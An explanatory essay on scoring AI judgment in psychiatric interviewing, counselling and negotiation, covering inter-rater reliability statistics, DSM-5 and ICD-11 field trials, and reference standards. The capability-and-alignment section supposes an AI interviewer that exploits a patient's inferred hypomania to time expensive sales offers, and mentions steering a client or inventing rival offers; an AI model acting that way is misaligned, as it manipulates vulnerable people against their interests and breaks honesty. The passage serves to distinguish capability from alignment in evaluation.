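# Evaluating AI Judgment Where the Right Answer Emerges Only Through Dialogue

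## Why is judgment hard to score when the answer comes out in conversation?

Evaluators usually score an AI system by comparing its output with an answer fixed in advance, such as the correct option in an exam question. They call this answer the reference standard, whether or not anyone knows it to be true. Researchers now test language models in psychiatric assessment, counselling and negotiation, which rarely have a reference standard at the outset. In each of them, much of the work is finding out, by talking to someone, what the answer depends on.

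Suppose a patient says she has felt low for two months, sleeps badly and no longer enjoys her work. One interviewer asks about the severity of her low mood, her appetite, her concentration and any thoughts of suicide, and concludes that she has depression. Another interviewer asks the same questions, but also asks whether she has ever had several days in a row of unusual energy and very little need for sleep. She remembers a week two years ago when she slept three hours a night, started two businesses and felt wonderful. After some follow-up, this interviewer concludes that she has bipolar disorder, in which periods of depression alternate with periods of abnormally high mood and energy (mania or, in its milder form, hypomania).

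Each diagnosis fits its own transcript. A reviewer who reads only the shorter interview will find sensible questions and a conclusion that follows from the replies. The interviewer's mistake was failing to ask another question, and nothing in the transcript shows that it is missing.

Doctors often face this problem with real patients. Niktabe and Massoubre (2026) explain in *Distinguishing bipolar disorder from unipolar depression in general practice* that the same depressive episode can belong to bipolar disorder or to unipolar depression, which is depression without any manic periods. Patients also tend to seek help when they are low, and one psychiatrist quoted in *Opportunities for digital health technology* said of telling the two apart at that point, "I don't think I can really tell." Patients may not volunteer their good periods either, according to *Detecting bipolarity using the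 Lebanese Arabic hypomania checklist (HCL-32)*, which gives an estimate of 39 depressive episodes for every hypomanic one in the form of the illness with milder highs. Missing this history can do serious harm. Niktabe and Massoubre report that diagnosis often comes more than ten years late, and that antidepressants can set off mania in people whose bipolar disorder nobody has recognised.

*Classification of bipolar disorder in psychiatric hospital* (Øiesvold, Nivison and colleagues, 2012) gives an idea of how often this happens. The study covered 250 patients on their first admission to two hospitals in northern Norway. Interviewers asked each patient a set schedule of questions about past as well as current symptoms. An experienced psychologist then made a diagnosis from the interview notes. Where the notes were thin or contradictory, she also used the admission records, which an assistant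 read aloud to her without the diagnostic opinions. She diagnosed bipolar disorder in 58 patients. The hospitals' own clinicians had diagnosed it in 17 of them and unipolar depression in 23.

Clinicians recognised mania in eight of the nine patients who were manic at the time, but bipolar depression in only six of the 42 who were depressed. Anyone on the ward can see a current mania, but a clinician learns of a manic episode from three years ago only if someone asks or the records mention it. Øiesvold and colleagues believe that clinicians who see depression tend not to ask about other symptoms. This is an inference, because they compared written diagnoses rather than recordings of the clinicians' interviews, but it fits the pattern well. Some of the 41 apparent misses may also be disagreements about where bipolar disorder begins, which specialists still dispute.

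The two interviewers in the example differ in elicitation, the skill of getting relevant information from a person by asking, following up and building trust. The example also shows why agreement is weak evidence of being right. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements give the same result. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what the evaluator intends. Ten interviewers who all leave out the question about high energy will have perfect reliability but poor validity, because they will all wrongly conclude that the patient has unipolar depression.

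### Three reasons for a missing label

A label is the entry in the answer key for a single case. Sometimes it is missing because the relevant fact stays hidden until someone asks about it. A relative or an old employer might be able to confirm the patient's week of little sleep. But to score an interviewer who never asked about it, an evaluator has to know what the patient would have said. A stored transcript can't show this, because its contents depend on what the interviewer chose to ask.

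Even a correct final diagnosis shows little about how the model questioned the patient. In *DIPSY*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) had language models interview simulated patients, each played by a language model working from a hidden profile. In one of their set-ups, GPT 5.4 reached the right diagnosis in 74% of interviews and averaged 15 turns, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 71% and averaged seven.

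In other cases everything relevant is already known and experts still read it differently. One psychiatrist may see hypomania where another sees a happy week after a long bad winter. Shin and colleagues asked two psychiatrists to rate the same diagnostic hypotheses and follow-up questions, taken from 46 interviews. Their agreement was 0.63 for the hypotheses and 0.77 for the questions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both were looking at the same material, so hidden information cannot explain the gap, and asking the patient more questions will not always close a gap like this one. A panel can vote, but most of the experts may be mistaken.

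Judgment is hardest to evaluate when the answer did not fully exist before the conversation. Suppose a woman comes to a counsellor undecided about leaving her marriage. An hour later she has a preference, which the counsellor's questions helped to form. Another good counsellor might have helped her reach a different decision without either counsellor having made a mistake. Her trust in the counsellor also depends on how the last half hour went, and it affects what she is willing to say next. An AI system in the counsellor's place could make its own prediction of what she wants come true by steering her towards it.

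All of these reasons apply in all three settings, but their importance varies. In psychiatric assessment, hidden facts seem to matter most, at least on the Norwegian figures, except near the borders between diagnoses, where differences of interpretation matter more. In counselling, the main reason is that the answer forms during the conversation, because many clients come to work out what they think. Hidden facts matter there too (a client may not mention drinking until the fifth session), but uncovering them is only part of the counsellor's job.

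Negotiation also depends mostly on hidden facts, but here the other side has a motive to hide them. The most important is the reservation value, the worst price or terms a negotiator would accept before walking away. Suppose a seller would go down to 80 and a buyer would go up to 100. Deals at 82 and 98 both count as agreements, yet the buyer's negotiator did far better at 82, and only someone who knows the seller's limit can judge how good either deal was. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* that negotiation, unlike mathematics or code, "has no intrinsic verifier". They address this with a simulated counterpart whose reservation value is visible to the evaluator but hidden from the AI negotiator.

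This works because the program sets the value before the first offer and never changes it. Real negotiators sometimes discover halfway through that they care more about the delivery date than the price. A test with fixed values leaves out that part of negotiation. That is a reasonable tradeoff for being able to score the rest, as long as nobody reads the score as covering both.

When there is no label for the right judgment, evaluators use substitutes. One is a simulated patient, for whom the facts are known because someone wrote the profile. Another is a rubric, a written set of criteria for each score. Experts can apply it, or a judge model can, meaning a language model that scores conversations against a rubric. A third is an outcome proxy, a later measurable result used in place of the label. In counselling, this might be a fall in the client's score on the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression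 questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. None of these restores the missing label, because real patients may not behave like the profile, graders can apply a poor rubric consistently, and a client's mood may improve because she found a new job.

### Interactive tests that do have an answer

A test can run as a conversation and still have a stable answer. The best-known current example is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and in a *Science* paper published the same day, 22 October. The system asks questions about a medical case, orders tests, revises its hypotheses and eventually commits to a diagnosis. Dominic King, who runs the company's health unit, contrasted this with multiple-choice exams in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), saying,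 "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests doctors and AI systems on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a published final diagnosis. The doctor or AI system first sees two or three sentences about the patient. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file, reveals only what the doctor or system asks for, and refuses vague requests. An early version replied "Not Available" whenever the published case lacked the requested information, which revealed which lines of inquiry were unproductive. The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper make up findings consistent with the rest of the case instead. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

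A judge model then compares the player's diagnosis with the published one on a five-point rubric. A score of 4 means the core disease is right and treatment would stay largely the same, and a score of 4 or higher counts as correct. Physicians independently graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the judge model's verdict on five.

MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of these very hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. The comparison was with individual physicians, not teams of specialists.

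One case from the 2025 paper closely resembles the low-mood example. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the orchestrator, suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a toxicology panel supported this, at a total cost of $795.

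This case also depended on one question. It can be scored because the published article names the diagnosis and a laboratory test can support it, but no blood test can settle whether a cheerful week two years ago was hypomania. The gatekeeper also reveals the fact in response to any clear enough question, kind or curt, while a real patient who is ashamed of drinking sanitiser may well deny it. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the gatekeeper as an "oracle" about the patient and focus on accuracy and cost, leaving aside conversational qualities such as empathy.

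The 83% is therefore strong evidence that an AI system can find hidden facts when the truth is settled and the source cooperates. It has little bearing on cases where experts disagree about what they heard, or where the conversation changes the answer. The journal cases also include no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds illness where there is none. The simulations also did not test whether patients fare better. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system and physicians will independently assess the same patients.

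### Capability and alignment

So far we have discussed capability, which is whether the system can find out what matters and draw the right inference from it. Alignment here means whether the system acts in the person's interest while doing so, and a system can fail at either one without failing at the other.

Suppose an AI interviewer, a system that asks questions and forms a judgment from the replies, replaces the interviewer who missed the patient's history. It is honest and considerate, protects her privacy, and urges her to see a doctor about her depression, but it never asks about periods of high energy. Because it treats her well, its failure is only one of capability, yet she may still end up on a drug that makes her illness worse.

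Now suppose that another system asks the question, follows up well, correctly infers a history of hypomania, and also infers that she spends freely during those periods. The company that runs it sells subscriptions, and the system holds back its most expensive offer until her messages suggest that her mood is rising. It uses its accurate picture of her condition against her. A test of diagnostic accuracy would give this system full marks, and a judge model probably would too if its rubric covered only the quality of the questions.

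Capability failures and alignment failures call for different evidence. An evaluator can check capability against a hidden profile or a published diagnosis, but to check alignment, they have to look at what the system did with the information and for whose benefit.

In negotiation it is less obvious whose interest should count, because an AI negotiator acts for one side. A buyer wants it to work out the seller's limit and press towards it. Inventing a rival offer might also get the buyer a better price, but it would be dishonest to the seller. Zhang and colleagues score the share of the available gain that the AI negotiator wins for its own side. They separately count how often it breaks the rules, for instance by agreeing to a price worse than its own side's reservation value. The rule count catches one narrow kind of misalignment, in which the system harms the party it represents. The other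 side's interests affect the score only by limiting what that side will accept.

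## How far do clinicians agree on a psychiatric diagnosis?

One way to score an AI interviewer is to compare its diagnoses with those of a clinician who has seen the same patients. But a mismatch is weak evidence that the AI is wrong if a second clinician would also have disagreed with the first. Evaluators therefore need to know the diagnosis's inter-rater reliability, which is the agreement between people who rate the same case independently. Published figures for psychiatric diagnoses range from no better than chance to nearly perfect, depending on the disorder, the clinic, the patients, and whether the two clinicians heard the same conversation.

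### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients, and each diagnoses depression in 30 of them. Both clinicians diagnose it in 15 patients, only the first does in another 15, only the second does in another 15, and neither does in the remaining 55. The clinicians agree about 15 + 55 = 70 patients, or 70%.

That sounds respectable, but two people who each handed out 30 diagnoses at random would also agree quite often. Both would say yes in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and no in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes 58% altogether. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the clinicians have covered:

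kappa = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.12 / 0.42 = 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

When both clinicians diagnose the same share of patients, kappa can be read more intuitively as the difference between two percentages. Of the 30 patients whom the first clinician diagnoses, the second also diagnoses 15, or 50%. Of the other 70, the second diagnoses 15, or 21%. The difference is 29 percentage points, which is kappa. The first opinion therefore helps predict the second, but a patient whom the first clinician diagnoses with depression has only an even chance of getting the same diagnosis from the second.

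Kappa suits yes-or-no diagnoses. For scores, such as a severity rating, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between patients. If the variance between patients is 30 and disagreement between clinicians about the same patient adds 10, the ICC is 30 / 40 = 0.75. If the same clinicians then rate patients on a ward where everyone is severely ill, and the variance between patients is only 10, the ICC drops to 10 / 20 = 0.50, although the clinicians disagree no more than before. Some versions of the ICC are also lower when one clinician always scores three points above another, while others are unaffected, so it matters which version a study used.

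*Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* used both measures. Trained interviewers questioned 60 people twice, nine days apart on average. Kappa for the diagnoses ranged from 0.30 for social anxiety disorder to 0.90 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). For the age at which a disorder began, the ICC was above 0.90 for most disorders. People seem to date the start of their troubles quite consistently, even for disorders where the diagnosis is less stable.

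Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible than kappa. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with either categories or scores, and it can weight a disagreement between "mild" and "severe" more heavily than one between "mild" and "moderate". It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The two clinicians above disagree about 30% of patients. If their 200 ratings were paired at random, 42.2% of the pairs would disagree on average. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.300 / 0.422 = 0.29, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

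The statistician Kilem Gwet's agreement coefficient, or AC, can give a very different answer from kappa because it estimates chance agreement differently. It assumes that raters agree by luck only when they are guessing, and that they guess less often when nearly all the ratings fall into one category. Suppose the same two clinicians now look for a rare disorder in 100 patients. Each diagnoses it in five, but only one patient receives the diagnosis from both. They also agree on the 91 patients whom neither diagnoses, so their total agreement is 92%. Kappa puts chance agreement at 90.5%, only slightly lower. Under Gwet's formula, an estimated 19% of the ratings are guesses and half of those match by luck, so chance agreement is only 9.5%.

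| | Common disorder | Rare disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed by each clinician | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Diagnosed by both | 15 | 1 |
| Raw agreement | 70% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Gwet's AC | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Both results for the rare disorder are correct, but they measure different things. AC gives the clinicians credit for the 91 patients neither of them diagnosed with the disorder. Kappa is low because they diagnosed it in almost entirely different people. If the rare condition were a high risk of suicide, an AC of 0.91 would be dangerously reassuring. But when a condition is rare, a handful of disagreements can lower kappa steeply, which makes it a harsh measure of raters who are right about nearly everyone. Readers can calculate either measure if a study reports the four underlying counts. All these measures are also used when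 experts rate an AI system's replies.

### Separate interviews: the DSM-5 field trials

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which sets out criteria for each disorder. Before publishing the fifth edition, DSM-5, in 2013, the association tested the proposed criteria at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports that 279 clinicians took part and 2,246 patients were enrolled. More than 86% of the patients had two diagnostic interviews, each with a different clinician.

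In this test-retest design, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. The organisers wanted a gap long enough to keep the two diagnoses independent and short enough that few patients would fall ill or recover in between. Clinicians did not know the patient's earlier diagnoses. They interviewed as they normally would, then used a computerised checklist to record which criteria the patient met.

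Clarke and colleagues calculated that, for a disorder affecting 5% of a clinic's patients, a precise estimate of kappa would need 28 cases, and finding them at random would take 560 patients. Each centre therefore sorted its patients by existing diagnosis or symptoms, took more from the rarer groups, and later weighted the results to match the clinic's normal mix of patients.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), by Regier, Narrow and colleagues, reports the results using a version of kappa that treats the two clinicians as interchangeable, which makes no difference in the worked examples above. Among adults, major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia) had the highest kappa, at 0.78. Kappa was 0.67 for PTSD, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder (the form with full mania), 0.54 for borderline personality disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.40 for alcohol use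 disorder. It was only 0.28 for major depressive disorder and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. For a proposed new diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression, it was almost exactly zero.

Depression is one of the most common reasons for seeing a psychiatrist, and its agreement figure is almost the same as in the first worked example. The criteria for major depression had not changed since the previous edition, so new wording can't explain the figure. Regier and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to patients who have several disorders at once. At the Houston centre, only a minority of patients with depression, PTSD, alcohol use disorder or generalised anxiety had just one of the four. One clinician might check for every disorder and diagnose all four, while another might decide that PTSD accounted for all the symptoms. They would then agree on PTSD and disagree on the other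 three. Houston's figures fit this pattern, at 0.69 for PTSD and 0.25 for depression.

Agreement also varied widely between centres. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. For borderline personality disorder it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston, and for depression it ranged from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 in Los Angeles. Bipolar II disorder, in which the highs are only hypomanic, is the most likely diagnosis for the patient with the week of little sleep. Only one centre tested it, and its kappa was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.64, which was too wide for Regier and colleagues to count the trial as successful.

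### Is 0.28 good enough?

The argument over how to interpret the trials' results began before anyone had seen them, when Helena Kraemer, a statistician who worked on the trials, and her colleagues proposed standards. They wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous", one between 0.6 and 0.8 would be cause for celebration, one between 0.4 and 0.6 was a realistic goal, and one between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable. They defended these standards by pointing out that separate examinations of the same patient often agree poorly in other areas of medicine. Doctors who judged anaemia by looking at the lining of the eyelid had kappas of 0.36 to 0.60, and findings from pelvic examinations had kappas of 0.07 to 0.26.

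Robert Spitzer, Janet Williams and Jean Endicott objected in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012). They pointed out that psychiatric researchers had traditionally regarded any kappa below 0.4 as poor. They also cited the field trial for the third edition of the manual, DSM-III, which Spitzer and Williams had run. When two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately in that trial, the overall kappa for the main clinical disorders was 0.66. They concluded that ordinary clinicians can reach at least 0.6, and that anything lower is a cause for concern. They also had a good answer to the medical comparisons. Kraemer's group had cited a study of children's skin infections with kappas of 0.39 to 0.43, but the researchers who ran that study had themselves called this reliability "poor".

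The DSM-III figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Clinicians in that trial could choose which patients to put forward, and the organisers trusted the two clinicians assessing each patient to work independently. If clinicians prefer clear cases or compare notes, kappa goes up. Regier and colleagues add that many of the diagnoses had fewer than six patients and that the results had no confidence intervals. The trial also reported agreement on broad groups of disorders. If one clinician diagnoses our patient with depression and the other with bipolar disorder, the DSM-5 trials count that as a disagreement on both diagnoses, but if the category is "affective disorders", the clinicians agree.

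Hand-picking patients, letting clinicians compare notes and using broad categories would all tend to raise the DSM-III figure, while small samples could have made it too high or too low. We therefore can't tell from it whether clinicians can reach 0.66 on major depression with typical patients, and nobody has rerun the old trial with the newer safeguards. Spitzer and his colleagues seem to me to have the stronger argument about labels, and Kraemer's side the stronger one about DSM-III.

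A kappa of 0.50 counts as "good" in the DSM-5 papers but "moderate" on another widely used scale. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, follow Krippendorff's convention, which treats any alpha below 0.67 as poor. One clinician's interview is an unreliable answer key for evaluating an AI system on depression, and errors in the key limit the score that even a perfect system could get. Regier and colleagues accept that a single assessment may not be enough for diagnoses with a kappa below 0.6.

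### A shared interview: the ICD-11 field study

The World Health Organization (WHO) has its own manual, the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (Reed, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) tested draft guidelines for the eleventh edition at 28 centres in 13 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Nigeria and Russia. The study involved 339 clinicians and 1,806 adult patients.

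The study used a joint-rater design, in which two clinicians judge the same interview. One clinician asked the questions while the other watched, and the observer could ask follow-up questions at the end. At some centres both also read the same extra material, such as the patient's file with earlier psychiatric diagnoses removed. Each clinician then independently recorded up to three diagnoses. The clinicians had about two hours of training for each set of disorders and no interview script.

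Kappa ranged from 0.45, for dysthymic disorder (a long-lasting, milder depression), to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. Most of the figures are well above those from the DSM-5 trials:

| Diagnosis | DSM-5 trials, separate interviews | ICD-11 study, shared interview |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Schizoaffective disorder | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Depression | 0.28 | 0.64 (single episode), 0.74 (recurrent) |
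| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Bipolar II disorder reached 0.62, so clinicians who hear the same account of a patient's highs agree fairly well on whether those highs count as hypomania.

However, agreement can be modest even when clinicians share an interview. In *ICD-11 Guidelines for mental and behavioral disorders of children and adolescents*, pairs of psychiatrists in Mexico City assessed 52 young patients in shared interviews. Their kappas for mood disorders, anxiety disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder were only 0.46 to 0.53.

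WHO published the finished manual in March 2024 and stated in it that field studies had confirmed its reliability. *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* notes that both clinicians in those reliability studies attended the same interview. The studies therefore support only the claim that clinicians who have the same information tend to apply the guidelines in the same way, which is narrower than many readers will assume.

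### What each design leaves out

Two clinicians can reach different diagnoses because they asked different questions, because the patient gave different answers, or because they interpreted the same answers differently. A joint-rater study removes the first two sources of disagreement. If the interviewer never asks about periods of high energy, the observer usually won't hear about them either. Reed and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to find faults in the guidelines, and differences in how thoroughly clinicians interviewed would have made those faults harder to find.

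A test-retest study keeps all three sources of disagreement, so it comes closer to what a patient faces when she sees a new doctor, but we can't tell from a low kappa which source caused it. Not all of the disagreement is error. Regier and colleagues note that successive interviews can bring out new information. For example, after the first interview a patient may ask her sister about a strange week two years ago and then give the second clinician a fuller history.

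Researchers can also test agreement by interviewing people twice with standardised questions. Weiyi Xie and colleagues pooled 46 studies of such interviews, with 8,146 participants, and found a kappa of 0.69, according to HealthDay's *diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026). Results varied greatly between studies. The review itself, *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (2026), reports higher agreement for substance use disorders than for other mental disorders, though the researchers could explain little of the variation. Standardised questions may well help, but people still answer the same question differently on different days.

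Boberg and colleagues instead removed the conversation. They gave written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor diagnosed one or two of the nine cases, choosing from a list of 30 diagnoses. Alpha was 0.48. Two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Experience made no significant difference. For one case, written to describe schizophrenia, 41% of the doctors chose obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia.

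Every doctor read the same words, so differences in questioning cannot explain any of this disagreement. Boberg and colleagues suggest that agreement is probably lower in everyday practice, because real interviews add sources of variation. They may be right, but the overall figure depends heavily on which cases they wrote. Four of the nine cases described schizophrenia or a related disorder, and these produced most of the disagreement. In the bipolar case, 94% of the doctors chose the expected diagnosis, and in the depression case 88% did. The bipolar case included the history they needed, which a doctor in a clinic would have had to ask for.

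### What this means for tests on transcripts

In many tests of language models in psychiatry, the model reads a fixed transcript or case description and gives a diagnosis, which the evaluator compares with a clinician's. The model is like the observer in a joint-rater study, because someone else has already decided what to ask, won the patient's trust and followed up vague replies. A high kappa shows that the model interprets the material much as the clinician did, but it is not evidence that the model could have obtained the material itself.

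The choice of comparison matters just as much. Suppose a model reads transcripts of recorded interviews and agrees with the interviewing clinicians about depression with a kappa of 0.60. That is far above the 0.28 between clinicians in the DSM-5 trials, but slightly below the 0.64 and 0.74 that Reed and colleagues found when a second clinician sat in the room. Neither comparison is sound, because the patients and criteria differ. The evaluator needs a second clinician to read the same transcripts, so that the model's kappa can be compared with a human one from the same material.

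An AI that conducts its own interviews needs a test-retest comparison. The AI and a clinician would each interview the same patient separately, in random order, and the evaluator would compare their agreement with the agreement between two clinicians who had done the same. Running the model twice on one transcript is a much weaker test because it measures only the model's consistency with itself.

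The data do not support attributing the difference between the table's two columns to elicitation. For bipolar I disorder, kappa is 0.84 with a shared interview and 0.56 with separate ones, a difference of 0.28. But within the DSM-5 trials, where every centre used the same design, kappa for bipolar I differed by 0.46 between the Mayo Clinic and San Antonio, so differences between clinics can be larger than the gap between the two studies.

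Agreement on PTSD was higher with separate interviews (0.67, for DSM-5) than with shared ones (0.49, for ICD-11). The DSM-5 figure is probably higher because it comes from two centres with veterans' hospitals, where about half the patients already had the diagnosis, and not because the clinicians heard different conversations. The ICD-11 figure rests on only 51 diagnoses under a new, narrower definition, which requires patients to re-experience the trauma as if it were happening now. Reed and colleagues found that clinicians still had trouble applying it.

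Other differences also complicate the comparison. More than half of the ICD-11 patients were in hospital, while most of the DSM-5 centres for adults saw only outpatients. A shared interview can also raise agreement in a way that has little to do with the patient's answers, because an observer who hears a colleague ask ten questions about voices can guess what the colleague suspects. Reed and colleagues state that the two sets of estimates are not comparable.

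A cleaner estimate would need both designs on the same patients. One clinician would record a video interview with each patient, a second would make a diagnosis from the recording, and a third would conduct a new interview a few days later. The difference between the two kappas would reflect the combined effect of new questions and new answers. To separate those effects, someone would have to ask the patient the original questions again in another interview.

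## What can serve as the reference when no test settles the diagnosis?

Psychiatrists have no blood test or scan for most of the disorders they diagnose, so anyone scoring an AI interviewer has to build the reference standard from human judgments. The easiest option is the diagnosis one clinician wrote in the patient's file, but using it means assuming that this clinician makes no mistakes. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, observe that this assumption biases the estimated error rates of everyone else, though it is tempting when the clinician is senior. When the senior doctor is wrong and a junior colleague is right, this method counts the junior's diagnosis as an error.

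### The ceiling on a perfect system's score

Suppose half the patients in a study have depression, and two clinicians agree about 70% of the patients. Suppose also that the clinicians are equally accurate, do as well with depressed patients as with the rest, and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.70

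This gives p ≈ 0.82, so each clinician is right about 82% of the patients. (The other solution, 0.18, describes clinicians who are usually wrong.) A perfect system would agree with a clinician only when that clinician was right, so it would score about 82%, an apparent error rate of 18%. A system as accurate as the clinicians, making mistakes independently of theirs, would score 70%.

Real clinicians are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes, because many learn the same habits in the same places. If the two clinicians agree on 70% of patients but are both wrong on 10%, each is right for only 75%, and the perfect system's score also falls to 75%. The evaluator can observe the 70% agreement but not how much of that agreement is shared error.

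This also makes it hard to interpret an AI system that scores above human agreement. In the original example, a system that scores 75% and makes independent mistakes must be right about 90% of the time, which is better than the clinicians. But a system that is right for 82% of patients, no better than a clinician, would score 82%, the same as the perfect system, if half of its mistakes matched the reference clinician's.

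Language models can learn such habits from the records they are trained on. If the doctors at a clinic seldom ask depressed patients about past highs, they will record many bipolar patients as having unipolar depression, and a model trained on those notes will tend to do the same. A system that matched the reference clinician 95% of the time would outscore the perfect system by 13 points while being wrong about at least 13% of the patients.

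### Structured interviews

Researchers can reduce the variation between clinicians by fixing the questions in advance. In the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), a trained interviewer works through the DSM criteria disorder by disorder. According to *Does method matter?*, researchers introduced structured interviews to improve reliability, after a comparison of American and British clinicians revealed very different diagnostic habits. These interviews have since become the gold standard in psychiatric research.

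An evaluator who uses the SCID as the reference assumes that the manual's criteria are correct and that patients answer the set questions accurately. A SCID interviewer would have asked the woman who had slept little for a week whether she had ever had periods of high energy, which is an advantage over many ordinary consultations. But the woman might still have forgotten that week, or remembered it only as a good one.

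The reference diagnosis depends considerably on whether the interview is structured or ordinary. A meta-analysis, *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair*, found only fair agreement between the two for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which doesn't establish which is closer to the truth. An AI interviewer that asks the same questions as the SCID, a structured interview, will also do better against a SCID reference, whether or not those are the best questions.

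### More experts, more information, more time

If three clinicians are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be right in about 91% of cases. Many researchers also have the experts discuss each case until they agree. The discussion may correct an oversight, or everyone may defer to the most senior person.

Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025), in *The LEADING guideline*, trace two influential versions of this approach. In 1982, James Leckman and colleagues introduced the "best-estimate diagnosis", in which expert clinicians review the patient's interview, medical records and relatives' accounts, and then reach a consensus. A year later, Robert Spitzer proposed the LEAD standard (longitudinal, expert, all data), which adds follow-up over time. He wanted a reference for checking a structured interview, so he couldn't use another one.

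*Diagnostic efficiency and validity of the DSM-oriented Child Behavior Checklist*, a Swedish study of young patients, shows how LEAD works in practice. Doctors first made diagnoses through structured interviews with patients and their parents. Assessors then reviewed those diagnoses using the later medical record, which had to cover at least six months and include either three further visits or significant information from a teacher or a senior clinician. They considered psychological tests, the patient's impairment, and treatment outcomes. The period that yielded new diagnostic information averaged 1.2 years.

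LEAD suits the bipolar example. Over a year, the woman may have another high while somebody is watching, or her sister may describe the previous one. The method assumes that extra information brings experts closer to the truth, which seems reasonable. But if a patient first becomes hypomanic eight months after her interview, the interviewer had no earlier episode to find. Eijsbroek and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which point in time the experts' diagnosis refers to. For an AI interviewer, the evaluator should also separate what the patient could have told it during the interview from what became apparent only later.

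Agreement between LEAD assessors can be very high. In *Screening efficiency of the Mood and Feelings Questionnaire*, two of the researchers independently applied the procedure to 30 cases and reached a kappa of 0.92 for depressive disorders. The DSM-5 field trials found a kappa of only 0.28 for major depression. But the two LEAD assessors worked from the same case information, much as raters do in a joint-rater study.

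Experts' expectations can also shape what they conclude from a full file. *Clinical and Methodological Factors Related to Reliability of the Best-Estimate Diagnostic Procedure* (1997) covered 134 people from large families in which schizophrenia or bipolar disorder was common. One team knew the relatives' diagnoses, while a panel of four psychiatrists worked from similar information with those diagnoses removed. The team and the panel disagreed about 20 people, and for 19 of them the team's diagnosis was closer to the family's predominant diagnosis.

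Readers often can't tell whether a study guarded against such problems. Eijsbroek and colleagues checked 30 published studies against their 20 reporting standards and found that the studies left a third of them unreported on average. Most gave no figure for agreement between the experts.

Using "all data" creates a further problem for AI evaluation, because the experts may rely on the same answers as the system. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* (2026) tested a language-based assessment against the average rating of two or three experienced psychotherapists. The therapists read reports that contained participants' own written responses, along with questionnaires, a clinical interview and clinical history. This made their ratings better informed, but a misleading answer could mislead both the therapists and the system. The overlap in evidence is greatest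 when experts see only the transcript of an AI-led interview.

### Later course and treatment response

Evaluators could also wait to see what happens to the patient. This idea owes much to Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, who wanted psychiatry to base its classifications on evidence instead of inherited principles. The method they published in 1970 has five parts: clinical description, laboratory studies, separation from other disorders, follow-up studies and family studies (Rodríguez Puente, 2026, *The DSM validation method and its decision points*). Kenneth Kendler added response to treatment in 1980. If people with one diagnosis usually recover and people with another usually get worse, the distinction between the diagnoses is at least informative.

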